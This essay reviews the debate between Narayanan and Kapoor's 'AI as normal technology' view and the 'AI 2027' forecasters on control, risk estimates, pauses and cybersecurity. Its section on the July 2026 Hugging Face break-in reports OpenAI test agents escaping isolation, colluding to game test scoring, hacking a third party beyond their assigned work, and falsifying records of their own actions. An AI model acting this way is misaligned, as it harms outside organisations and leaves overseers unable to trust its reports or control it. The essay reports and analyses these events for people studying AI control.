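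Narayanan also called it dangerous to think in terms of humans against AI, because this assumes that all AI systems will collude to pursue the same goal. He wants developers to design AI systems so that the best defence against a malfunctioning one is another AI. He argued that even if nobody understands exactly what training has produced, people can use AI tools to detect deception, and that those tools will improve as AI does.

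Kokotajlo called research on control "great" and thought it sensible to assume that any AI might be trying to kill you and to build checks accordingly. But he objected that AI companies were investing too little in it. He predicted that they would do it badly, especially while rushing to automate their own research, and would lose control.

Narayanan answered that what OpenAI does doesn't matter very much, because the organisations that use AI have their own reasons to be careful. A chatbot on Air Canada's website once gave a customer wrong information, and the airline had to compensate him for his loss. Narayanan said that if a company is liable even for a simple chatbot, it will have to find ways to control AI before it can use the technology for anything serious. One start-up already sold insurance against chatbots' mistakes, which he counted as a form of control.

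Kokotajlo recognised this as a key point of disagreement. He agreed that businesses were cautious in 2025, but imagined Narayanan in 2028 writing newspaper articles against letting superintelligences run factories while the president shouted him down about China. Narayanan doubted that companies would gain enough from unsupervised AI to justify the risk. He expected it to be only slightly more efficient than supervised AI in most industries, and said that good supervision involves much more than a person approving every decision. Kokotajlo thought the gain would be massive in many fields.

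Kokotajlo and Narayanan agreed that a society relying on alignment alone has already made a serious mistake. Kokotajlo said that if people let an army of superintelligences into the economy and so have to make sure it has the right values, they have "already messed up as a civilization". Narayanan said that alignment becomes a pressing concern only after many other missteps, such as giving AI legal authority.

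Much of the remaining disagreement was about how soon superintelligence might arrive. Kokotajlo asked what would happen if it arrived by the end of 2027. Narayanan said he would then have been badly wrong about the timing, and that if control research hadn't sped up as well, "we're in a bad place". Kokotajlo said he would be much more optimistic if the world had another 15 years to work on control and alignment. Narayanan's confidence in control therefore depends partly on his arguments that AI will progress slowly.

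### Whether "AI 2027" could fulfil itself

Narayanan complained that "AI 2027" encourages an arms race, because each country in such a race arms itself when it expects the other to, and a convincing forecast that both will race gives each a reason to begin. He said only this kind of mutual fear could lead Americans to suspend civil liberties to build AI faster.

Kokotajlo called this his "number one concern" about the scenario. He believed the companies were heading for such a race anyway, and said their lobbyists would raise the subject of China with the president within a year if he didn't. He also stressed that he was predicting the race, not recommending it.

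This is a reasonable defence as far as the companies are concerned, but Kokotajlo also wanted to alert people who hadn't thought about superintelligence, and some of them could conclude that their country had better win. The scenario can't be an effective warning without some of this risk.

Narayanan's forecast could also influence events. He intends it to, since he offers "normal technology" as both a prediction and advice. If a company concluded from it that control was easy, the company might neglect control. Nobody has measured the effect of either forecast, so the charge remains plausible but unproven.

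### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether its agents could turn known software weaknesses into working attacks. It launched tens of thousands of agents, intending to keep each one isolated from the rest. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI control, investigated how a group of AI agents had behaved. One of the three was Ajeya Cotra, who had debated Narayanan the year before. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

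The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test, so that they could get a pass on tasks they couldn't do. They joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned work. Some also tampered with the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it checked.

Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents were active inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. They reached an internal database, secret credentials, some of the company's source code, and five customers' datasets.

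METR's account has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, though METR says any important cuts are marked. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its editing decisions.

The agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission. They got in because they were good at hacking, so their capability gave them power without any lobbying or rivalry with China. In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had defined power more broadly, as "the ability to modify one’s environment", and permission is only one way to gain that ability. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which defends their view, grants that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Withholding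 permission therefore protects much better against an AI that seeks to run a hospital than against one that can hack into its systems.

### What the agents' cooperation means for AI guards

Narayanan had objected to the assumption that AI systems would act together, but these agents did, even though OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. Many of them had the same immediate problem, so they didn't need a grand common purpose. They divided the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some took part in experiments that could make them fail their own task, to get information for the group.

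Only a small minority of the agents in the test joined the attack, though more than half of those that joined the discussion did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, posted on LessWrong, describes one agent that recognised the plan as malicious and refused.

This shows that a company can't count on its AI guards being independent just because there are many of them. A guard might end up helping the systems it watches if it can talk to them or benefits when they succeed. A guard also needs records that those systems can't alter. None of this rules out using AI to guard AI, since the agents here were taking a test, not guarding one another.

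The investigation shows how much people already need AI for this work. Three people couldn't read more than a thousand extremely long transcripts in the time they had, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones. More than 40 organisations have since joined an alliance led by Nvidia to share open security tools. Narayanan's idea that stronger AI will also strengthen defences works only if the defenders can use it.

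### Why the damage was limited

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the break-in supports their expectation of gradual change. The agents' misbehaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and were "incompetent at hiding their traces". If dangerous behaviour usually appears in a clumsy form first, people have time to respond. This counts against the part of "AI 2027" in which an AI conceals its aims until it is very powerful. The agents at Hugging Face also seem to have been trying to get a good test score, a far more limited aim than taking over the world.

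Hugging Face's downstream defences also worked, at least in part, as a spam filter does against phishing, but only after the agents had got in. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and suspected an AI agent before it knew whose it was. The programmer Willison dates Hugging Face's disclosure of the attack to 16 July and OpenAI's admission of responsibility to 21 July.

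It is less clear that anyone contained the agents. Activity fell after many of their runs ended on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why so many ended at once. Agents later compromised some of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which METR did not investigate. Known incidents are also weak evidence that AI is bad at hiding, since people are most likely to discover the incidents in which it hid badly. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which one of the investigators wrote in a personal capacity, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

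### Who was right about the companies

Kokotajlo had predicted that AI companies would neglect control, and in this case he was right. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident. She thinks talk of rogue agents lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products sound powerful. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known control methods would have been enough, and admit they were "too confident" that companies would take basic precautions.

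They also concede that they paid too little attention to risks while a company is developing and testing a model. This weakens Narayanan's reply about Air Canada. Hugging Face hadn't chosen to deploy OpenAI's agents, so being cautious about adopting AI wouldn't have protected it from them, and what OpenAI does matters a great deal in such cases.

Narayanan's prediction of a backlash was more accurate. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that by November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were looking into the incident. They warn that investigators who focus on the agents' behaviour may end up making OpenAI's defence for it, when they should be examining its managers' decisions.

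These officials were responding to an embarrassing failure by a company that had little to offer them in return. Kokotajlo's prediction was about a government that believes superintelligence will decide its rivalry with China, and it remains untested.

Narayanan and Kapoor now write less confidently about control. In 2025 they thought it needed no scientific breakthroughs, but in September 2026 they wrote that it is "not a solved problem" and that keeping up with more capable agents will take new research. They also want existing methods turned into tools companies can use, and standards for how companies organise themselves so that staff use them. This brings them closer to Alexander's view that today's methods suit today's systems. However, they are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with AI if people invest in it, and they still expect extra money to do more good in control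 than in alignment.

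## Whether uncertain risks should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they could be wrong about AI. Governments still have to decide what to do about a catastrophe that might be impossible. Many safety researchers would start by estimating how likely it is, but Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can estimate this well enough to justify restricting AI.

According to the publisher's summary of *AI Snake Oil*, the book explains why AI isn't an *existential risk*, one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and tells readers to worry far more about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself. The reviewer in Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk* called the chapter on this his favourite case for scepticism. A reviewer for Jotwell, a legal scholarship site, considered this the book's most important argument but found it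 only half formed there, and said the two authors had developed it in separate essays. Forecasters and safety advocates replied mostly to those essays.

### The case against using P(doom)

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* drew the most direct replies of any essay. They published it in AI as Normal Technology in July 2024, two months before the book. They don't mind people estimating P(doom) for their own purposes, but they object to governments using the estimates, because a government that limits people's freedom has to be able to explain why. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for the evidence before doing anything.

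A forecaster can justify a probability with a *reference class*, a set of similar past events. Insurers, for instance, predict a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For human extinction from AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low risk, but that this estimate would apply only to current AI.

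Forecasters can also use a precise model. Nobody has seen an asteroid end civilisation, but astronomers can work out how often large impacts happen from the thousands of small ones they have seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact must be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI, which Cotra used in 2020, compares the computing power of AI systems with that of the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider its assumptions much shakier and say it doesn't address loss of control at all.

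That leaves personal judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which experts on AI and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. They gave these probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

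Few participants changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons the participants gave and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer, with no quantitative models behind it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of very rare risks can be trusted. They imagine two forecasters. One knows the true probability of every event. The other does too, but never gives a forecast below 1%, so she greatly exaggerates very rare risks. The two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better score, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect the exaggeration.

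Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so chance differences between the questions hide the difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under the first rule, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Checking one person's rare predictions is easier still. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events that practically never happen. None of them will happen, and if 1% had been right, there would have been only about a 5% chance of that. Asking about enough rare risks can therefore show whether someone generally exaggerates them. It still can't show whether someone who judges other rare risks well also judges this one well, so the lack of a reference class is the more serious problem.

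Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They acknowledge that forecasters might have reasons to guess too low, but set these aside. In their view, whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom has to justify the estimate.

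### What forecasters replied

Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, answered in August 2024 with *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argued that everyone with an opinion on AI policy relies on probabilities, even if they don't state them. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that good policies should help even if the risk is "negligible", and that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Hickman asked by how much, and pointed out that people understand words like "negligible" very differently.

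Hickman gave the example of two people who put the risk of extinction at one in a million and at 10%. AI then helps someone shut down the American power grid for a day. The first person had given such an attack a 1% chance, and raises her estimate of the extinction risk to one in a thousand. The second had expected such an attack and hardly changes his estimate. Hickman's arithmetic is wrong, because the first person's original estimate had to include the possibility of an attack followed by extinction. The attack can therefore raise that estimate at most a hundredfold, to one in 10,000. But the mistake rather supports Hickman's argument, since nobody could have found it if the first person had just said "very unlikely".

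Hickman also cited Metaculus's record on Ukraine. Its forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before it happened. Two days before the second forecast, Al Jazeera had published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The forecasts were impressive, but countries have often invaded their neighbours, and Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasters do well at geopolitics. Nuclear war is a better example for her, because governments plan for it even though it is so hard to forecast. She quotes the nuclear policy expert James Acton, who compares forecasting it to predicting a modern American election using only the results from before 1804.

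Liron Shapira more harshly called the essay "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology" in Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024). Bayesians treat a probability as a measure of how strongly a person believes something, so anyone can have one for AI doom. Narayanan and Kapoor had largely granted this. They linked to an article by Scott Alexander defending probabilities for unique events, and said they objected only to basing policy on estimates that nobody could justify.

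A reader raised a more difficult objection in a comment under the essay, writing that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions would increase it. They want policies that still help if the risk is negligible, but a cautious government should also want policies that help if it is high. Their answer has to rely on the burden of proof, a principle about how governments should treat citizens. The principle is reasonable, but someone who thinks a mistake could kill everyone may reasonably give it less weight.

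Ben Garfinkel, who co-wrote the parody about super-sized machines, explains in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* (2022) why the worry might last even if it were unfounded. Garfinkel imagines giving several new threats a 10% chance each of leading to disaster. Greater clarity about any one of them would be reassuring about 90% of the time, so people stop worrying about most of the risks they can analyse and keep worrying about those they can't. This is a good reason not to treat lasting worry as evidence of danger, but it doesn't justify lowering the 10% for a risk that nobody has managed to analyse.

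### Asteroids and nuclear war

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor proposed the category of *speculative risk*, meaning a risk whose true size may be zero, where further research could show whether it is. Early in 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. More measurements then settled whether it was on course to hit. By contrast, if an analyst gives nuclear war a 10% chance in the next decade, most of the uncertainty is about what people will do, and more observation won't remove it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore count the asteroid as a speculative risk, but not nuclear war.

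Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in the same category as the asteroid. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible seizes all the world's resources, including those people need to survive. Narayanan and Kapoor say this assumes that someone would give great power to a system with no common sense. They argue that if a robot stole paperclips from a shop because it was told to fetch them quickly, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before they let it run anything important. They accept that an AI might instead pretend to be aligned until it had power, but they consider this an engineering problem. They think research can show whether the assumptions behind these scenarios are true.

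In his reply with the AI Futures Project, Alexander says the distinction is incoherent because forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and a quarter put it at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold in their estimates of a person's yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. He argues that an all-knowing god would put the probability of nuclear war or AI catastrophe at either 0% or 100%, and that people have to guess because they lack facts that could be decisive, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan or whether future AIs will behave like agents. Alexander grants that AI is the harder case but considers this a difference of degree.

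Forecasts of AI risk are more spread out than forecasts of nuclear war when measured as a ratio, but less so in percentage points. The upper quartile for nuclear war is two and a half times the lower one, while for the AI experts in the 2022 tournament it is 48 times the lower one, which fits what Narayanan and Kapoor say about AI. In percentage points, the quartiles are 24 points apart for nuclear war and about 12 for AI. A government weighing costs and benefits multiplies the probability by the harm, so for equal harm the relevant difference is the one in percentage points.

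Alexander also argues that the distinction would be dangerous even if it made sense. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" looked at how fast it was spreading and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" thought that very bad outcomes were unlikely, even if they couldn't say exactly why, because the world usually doesn't change that quickly. Alexander recalls that people dismissed the danger because there was "no evidence" for some of the steps that led to it. He concedes that other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. He asks only that people who are very uncertain not act as if they were sure they were safe.

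Narayanan and Kapoor made reducing uncertainty a main aim of policy. They never told governments to ignore speculative risks, and Alexander says he inferred that advice. Their asteroid example also supports his position better than theirs, because astronomers who learned of a 2% chance of impact measured more carefully. If a risk is speculative in this sense, that is a reason to investigate it quickly.

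The distinction is still useful, but AI risk falls on both sides of it. Researchers can study whether a particular training method produces deceptive systems, much as astronomers can study an asteroid's path. Predicting whether a company in a hurry will use that method anyway is more like predicting nuclear war. And unlike an asteroid's path, which stays the same while astronomers measure it, AI systems keep changing, so a reassuring result about one may not apply to the next.

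Narayanan and Kapoor don't apply their standard evenly. They consider the erosion of social trust a serious risk of AI, but Alexander points out that nobody has a precise model of it. He adds that their worry about AI entrenching discrimination might also fail their test that policy shouldn't limit freedom because of controversial beliefs. They could reply that societies have seen lost trust and discrimination before, so these risks at least have a reference class. But that reply would rely on the kind of loose historical comparison they reject when others use it to discuss extinction.

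### "Some version of a pause"

In a conversation with Narayanan in April 2025, Cotra tried to find out what evidence would be enough for him to support pausing AI development. She asked him to imagine a randomised trial in which AI talked ordinary high school students through making smallpox, and helped them order the DNA and get past the suppliers' identity checks. She then asked whether he would support a pause until the suppliers had improved their checks and the AI failed at the task.

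Narayanan thought the world was very badly prepared for pandemics, with or without AI. If AI was becoming able to help cause one, he hoped regular testing would reveal this in stages, so that governments could respond gradually. He preferred screening materials and checking customers to a pause in AI development, which he called "one of the least effective ways" to reduce the danger, though he said he had low confidence in this.

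Cotra asked what should happen to AI development while governments were still fixing the supply chain. Narayanan granted that he "could see some version of a pause being warranted", but only if the evidence from the trial was compelling and a pause would make it harder for attackers to get the dangerous ability. A pause could do that only if open models, which anyone can download and run, were well behind the best models.

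Accepting that an experiment could justify stopping was a real concession, but the condition about open models is hard to meet. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) puts the gap between the best models and widely available ones at a few months at most. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from IAPS, a policy institute more worried about AI, puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones. A pause by American companies alone would therefore keep the ability from attackers for less than a year.

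Cotra recognised that if the trial took place in 2027 and went badly, people might wish they had restricted powerful open models in 2025, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Narayanan's condition depends partly on a policy he opposes. Cotra didn't claim to have the answer, because open models also let outsiders do safety research and see for themselves how capable AI has become.

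### Legitimacy and early warning

Narayanan agreed that being able to restrict open models had some value, but doubted that this justified the drawbacks. He asked whether would-be attackers were held back by a lack of AI advice, and how restrictions compared with other defences. He was more concerned about legitimacy, arguing that a government that takes away freedoms because of "speculative future risks with unquantified probabilities" would quickly lose people's trust. He gave the example of SB 1047, a fairly weak California AI safety bill, which had united companies protecting their profits with scholars who objected on principle.

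In his reply with the AI Futures Project, Alexander calls the argument about open models a straw man. He expects companies' own models to become dangerous well before open ones, and says most proposals restrict large companies or depend on treaties between countries. He also questions whether spreading AI widely makes a society better at responding to surprises. He asks whether a government that suddenly had to cut off money to terrorists would rather deal with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

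Narayanan argues for spreading AI because he thinks it would give early warning. He thinks developers should assume that any model can escape and copy itself. If weak models spread first, he argues, people can build up something like an immune system against stronger ones, but they will be unprepared if a barrier holds until a very powerful model gets through. Cotra replied that the defence might fail if misaligned AIs worked together, and that the transition might be too quick for much warning.

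He expected gradual progress, partly because he thought it was the natural course and partly because he thought good measurement would make it gradual. He also said that without this assumption, people could justify almost any precaution, just as they could by arguing that aliens might land tomorrow. This argument explains why he wants warnings that everyone can observe, but it is not evidence that they will come.

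They did agree that AI companies should be more transparent about how they use AI internally. Transparency would provide the warning that Narayanan's argument depends on, and would restrict companies much less than a ban on open models would. He asked why anyone would push for the stronger measure before achieving the weaker one.

### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in reply to Derek Thompson, who had accepted their view of AI and jobs but not their view of AI's dangers. They call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of making law. They don't rule out such measures, but they want a stronger justification for each of these features.

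They argue that restriction would also work badly. Governments can limit nuclear weapons because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are public. To keep dangerous models from spreading, a government would have to license each release and perhaps control what researchers publish. In the 1990s the United States restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it. It later dropped most of those rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

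They would rather spend the effort on resilience. For cyberattacks, this means using AI to find weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying outside experts to report them. For biological weapons, it means screening orders for DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, takes a position between the two sides in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She agrees that dangerous abilities will spread, since a high-end gaming chip can often do what required a world-class computing cluster only a couple of years earlier. But she objects that opponents of restriction often stop there, as if showing that restriction fails made the danger disappear. She calls the delay before abilities spread an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which defenders know what attackers will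 soon be able to do.

Narayanan and Kapoor now accept part of this, writing that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run. The American government tried it in 2026. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration banned worldwide access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, and stopped OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public. It lifted both restrictions at the end of June. Such a delay is useful only if someone strengthens defences in the meantime, and Narayanan and Kapoor say the American government is bad at the patient, coordinated work this requires. That is a serious weakness in their plan, since resilience needs far more people to act than restriction does.

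### Whether attackers are gaining on defenders

Cotra also asked Narayanan whether there was any level of AI capability that humanity should choose not to reach, at least for some years. He said he would be convinced of this if attackers gained on defenders in cybersecurity as AI improved. That would suggest that, at some level of capability, defenders couldn't use AI as well as attackers could, so "maybe we should consider where to apply the brakes". In April 2025 he saw no such evidence in any field.

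He wanted to measure this by having automated attackers fight automated defenders. DARPA, the American military's research agency, had run a two-year contest of this kind, ending in 2016, and as far as he knew nobody had repeated it. Without a repeat, the balance between attack and defence is hard to judge. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways AI could affect cyber conflict, some helping attackers and others defenders, and concludes that there is no single answer.

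There is now little doubt that AI models can carry out cyberattacks. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models had broken into its most difficult simulated company network in every run they completed. The institute had not deliberately left a way in, and GPT-6.2 Astra typically did it for $168. However, the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave them some extra access, and nobody was defending the network. The test therefore measured only attack and does not settle Narayanan's question about the contest between attack and defence.

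KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to connect fewer of their systems to the internet. The NCSC's reports on real attacks are more relevant to the balance between attackers and defenders. On 3 November, Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that defenders were benefiting too. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds of weaknesses in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching increase in the number of weaknesses attackers exploited.

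Three weeks later the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers combining hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency believed good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

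These attacks don't clearly meet Narayanan's condition. If ordinary precautions would have stopped them, the defenders didn't lose because AI was less useful to them than to the attackers. The attackers also relied on open models and resold access, which supports his doubts about restriction, since limits on a company's newest model wouldn't have stopped them.

But the evidence is worse for him than in 2025. The NCSC was assessing attacks by people using cheap models, and the AI Security Institute has since shown what the best models can do to a well-protected network. If open models are only months behind, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, attackers could have similar abilities in 2027. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and called for urgent investment in resilience.

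Precautions also protect only the organisations that take them. Schools, hospitals and government agencies that take years to adopt AI will be just as slow to adopt better defences, and attackers won't wait for them. In May, Narayanan and Kapoor expected that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, as the first internet worms did, and that defenders would recover. They haven't said how long attackers would have to stay ahead for it to count as the shift Narayanan described to Cotra.

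## The joint statement of November 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor spent much of 2025 arguing with the people behind "AI 2027", then published a statement of shared beliefs with three of them, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen. The statement began at a two-day workshop hosted in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Kapoor, Larsen and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, looked for questions about the next few years on which the two camps strongly disagreed. They were all surprised to find none. Carlini wrote the first draft based on his conversations with the others at CSET, at an AI conference called the Curve and elsewhere. The others rewrote it several times until they were satisfied it represented their views, and Asterisk published it on 12 November.

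The failure is less surprising than it seemed to them, because both camps expect fairly slow change until AI can automate AI research. They disagree mainly about what happens after that, so ordinary events before then will be weak evidence of who is right.

The statement has eleven points. Five are about how AI will develop, two are about alignment and control, and four are about policy.

### What each side conceded

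The first two points depend on the term *strong AGI*. The signatories use it for AI that can learn, adapt, handle new situations, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and they nickname it "humans in the cloud".

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accept that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They think that until then, when AI takes over a task, the people who did it will probably be able to move to another. When AI takes over part of AI research, another part will become the bottleneck, so research will speed up but not dramatically. Industries will hand over tasks slowly, as they come to trust the systems and reorganise their work to use them.

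Narayanan and Kapoor accept in return that if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within ten years, it would not be normal at all, and their view would have "failed" and/or be "no longer useful".

Neither side conceded as much as this suggests. Kokotajlo had already told Narayanan in June that he expected the economy of 2027 to look much like that of 2025. He, Lifland and Larsen add in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, especially if it takes a long time to get from matching top humans in most jobs to matching them in nearly all. Much of the argument is about that period. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded a point about something they don't expect to happen. They think that whether a system counts as AGI depends on its environment as well as its design, and that nobody will build strong AGI in a laboratory by making language models bigger. In their view,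 it would have to learn from the real world, which takes time, and their framework could survive if it arrived slowly enough.

Both points also follow largely from the definition. If AI can do virtually everything that people can, faster and more cheaply, then workers who lose one task have no other work to move to. If it can't, some tasks remain for them. Someone could accept both points and still believe almost anything about when strong AGI will arrive.

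The two sides still disagree widely about when strong AGI will arrive. The three forecasters gave median dates of 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2033 (Larsen) and 2035 (Lifland). Narayanan and Kapoor gave no median, but they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, which by the shared definition puts strong AGI no earlier than about 2075. They think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, as machines now do most physical work, and that people would still control AI and decide how to use it.

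### Alignment, control and policy

All the signatories agree that alignment is unsolved. They expect AI systems to remain misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests miss, so they say people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and give none enough power to cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued something close to this in their essay. The two in turn supported more research on alignment, including ways to check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble and to study its inner workings. The forecasters still think alignment is essential for strong AGI, because they expect control to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

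According to the heading of the seventh point, AIs must not make important decisions or control critical systems. The text is narrower and applies only to current AI and to autonomous control of such things as nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions. In a footnote, the forecasters leave open the possibility of handing over important decisions later, once someone has rigorously shown that the AI is aligned or under adequate control. The two camps can therefore agree on the rule for now while disagreeing about whether it should ever end.

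The signatories call for companies to disclose their safety measures, for independent auditors to test models during and after training, and for stronger protection for whistleblowers. They also want governments to hire people who understand AI well enough to follow it. They agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders will learn to use it against threats such as cyberattacks. They also agree that an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be dangerous if it happened in secret. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that one would happen, but they want the public to have the same information either way.

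The statement doesn't mention China, which Narayanan and Kokotajlo had argued about at length. It also doesn't propose slowing AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor had explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why they wanted to start with modest measures. They expected even these to be hard to put into practice, and thought that if the measures failed there was little hope for anything more radical.

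### The shared forecasts a year later

| Shared forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI could match experts on the main benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Ahead of schedule |
| AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029 | Open |
| AI won't work alone for long periods before strong AGI | Overtaken, if a week counts as long |
| AI won't independently discover new science by early 2029 | Overtaken in mathematics |
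| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Kokotajlo and Lifland are much less sure |

The benchmark forecast covered every test of capability in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. The signatories thought it possible that a single system would outscore the best humans on all of them, without special tuning for each one. A forecast that something is possible is hard to get wrong, but this one has held up well. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues wrote in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (2026) that AI had started to saturate most major benchmarks and that many updated versions were also nearly saturated.

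Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that high benchmark scores would prove little, because they don't show that AI can do the jobs the benchmarks are supposed to represent. For example, many AI solutions on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, pass the automatic checks, but the people who maintain the software would reject them. The forecasters agree that there is a gap between benchmark scores and real-world ability but think it is smaller. They regard some tests, such as RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems, as important evidence of how soon AI could automate AI research.

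For booking flights, the signatories compared AI with a human travel agent, who might choose a departure time the customer dislikes but wouldn't send them to London instead of Paris. They thought that in 2029 an AI might still get lost on an airline's website, fail to book anything and then lie about it. This now seems pessimistic, since some users' assistants were already booking trains in 2026, but the forecast was about reliability, and agents still make roughly this kind of mistake. When Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues had an agent publish an app in Apple's App Store, it succeeded but forgot where to find the right login details and gave Apple's reviewers a made-up phone number. The process cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had approved it. The forecasters thought such flaws would probably disappear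 within ten years, and plausibly within five. Narayanan and Kapoor expected them to last much longer.

The forecast about working alone now looks wrong, because agents that neither camp would call strong AGI have since taken on large projects by themselves. In January 2026 hundreds of agents at the software company Cursor spent a week building a web browser without interruption. They wrote more than a million lines of code, and the browser could display simple websites but was far from ready for the public. The next month Carlini himself had Claude write a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer, for about $20,000. It could compile the core of the Linux operating system.

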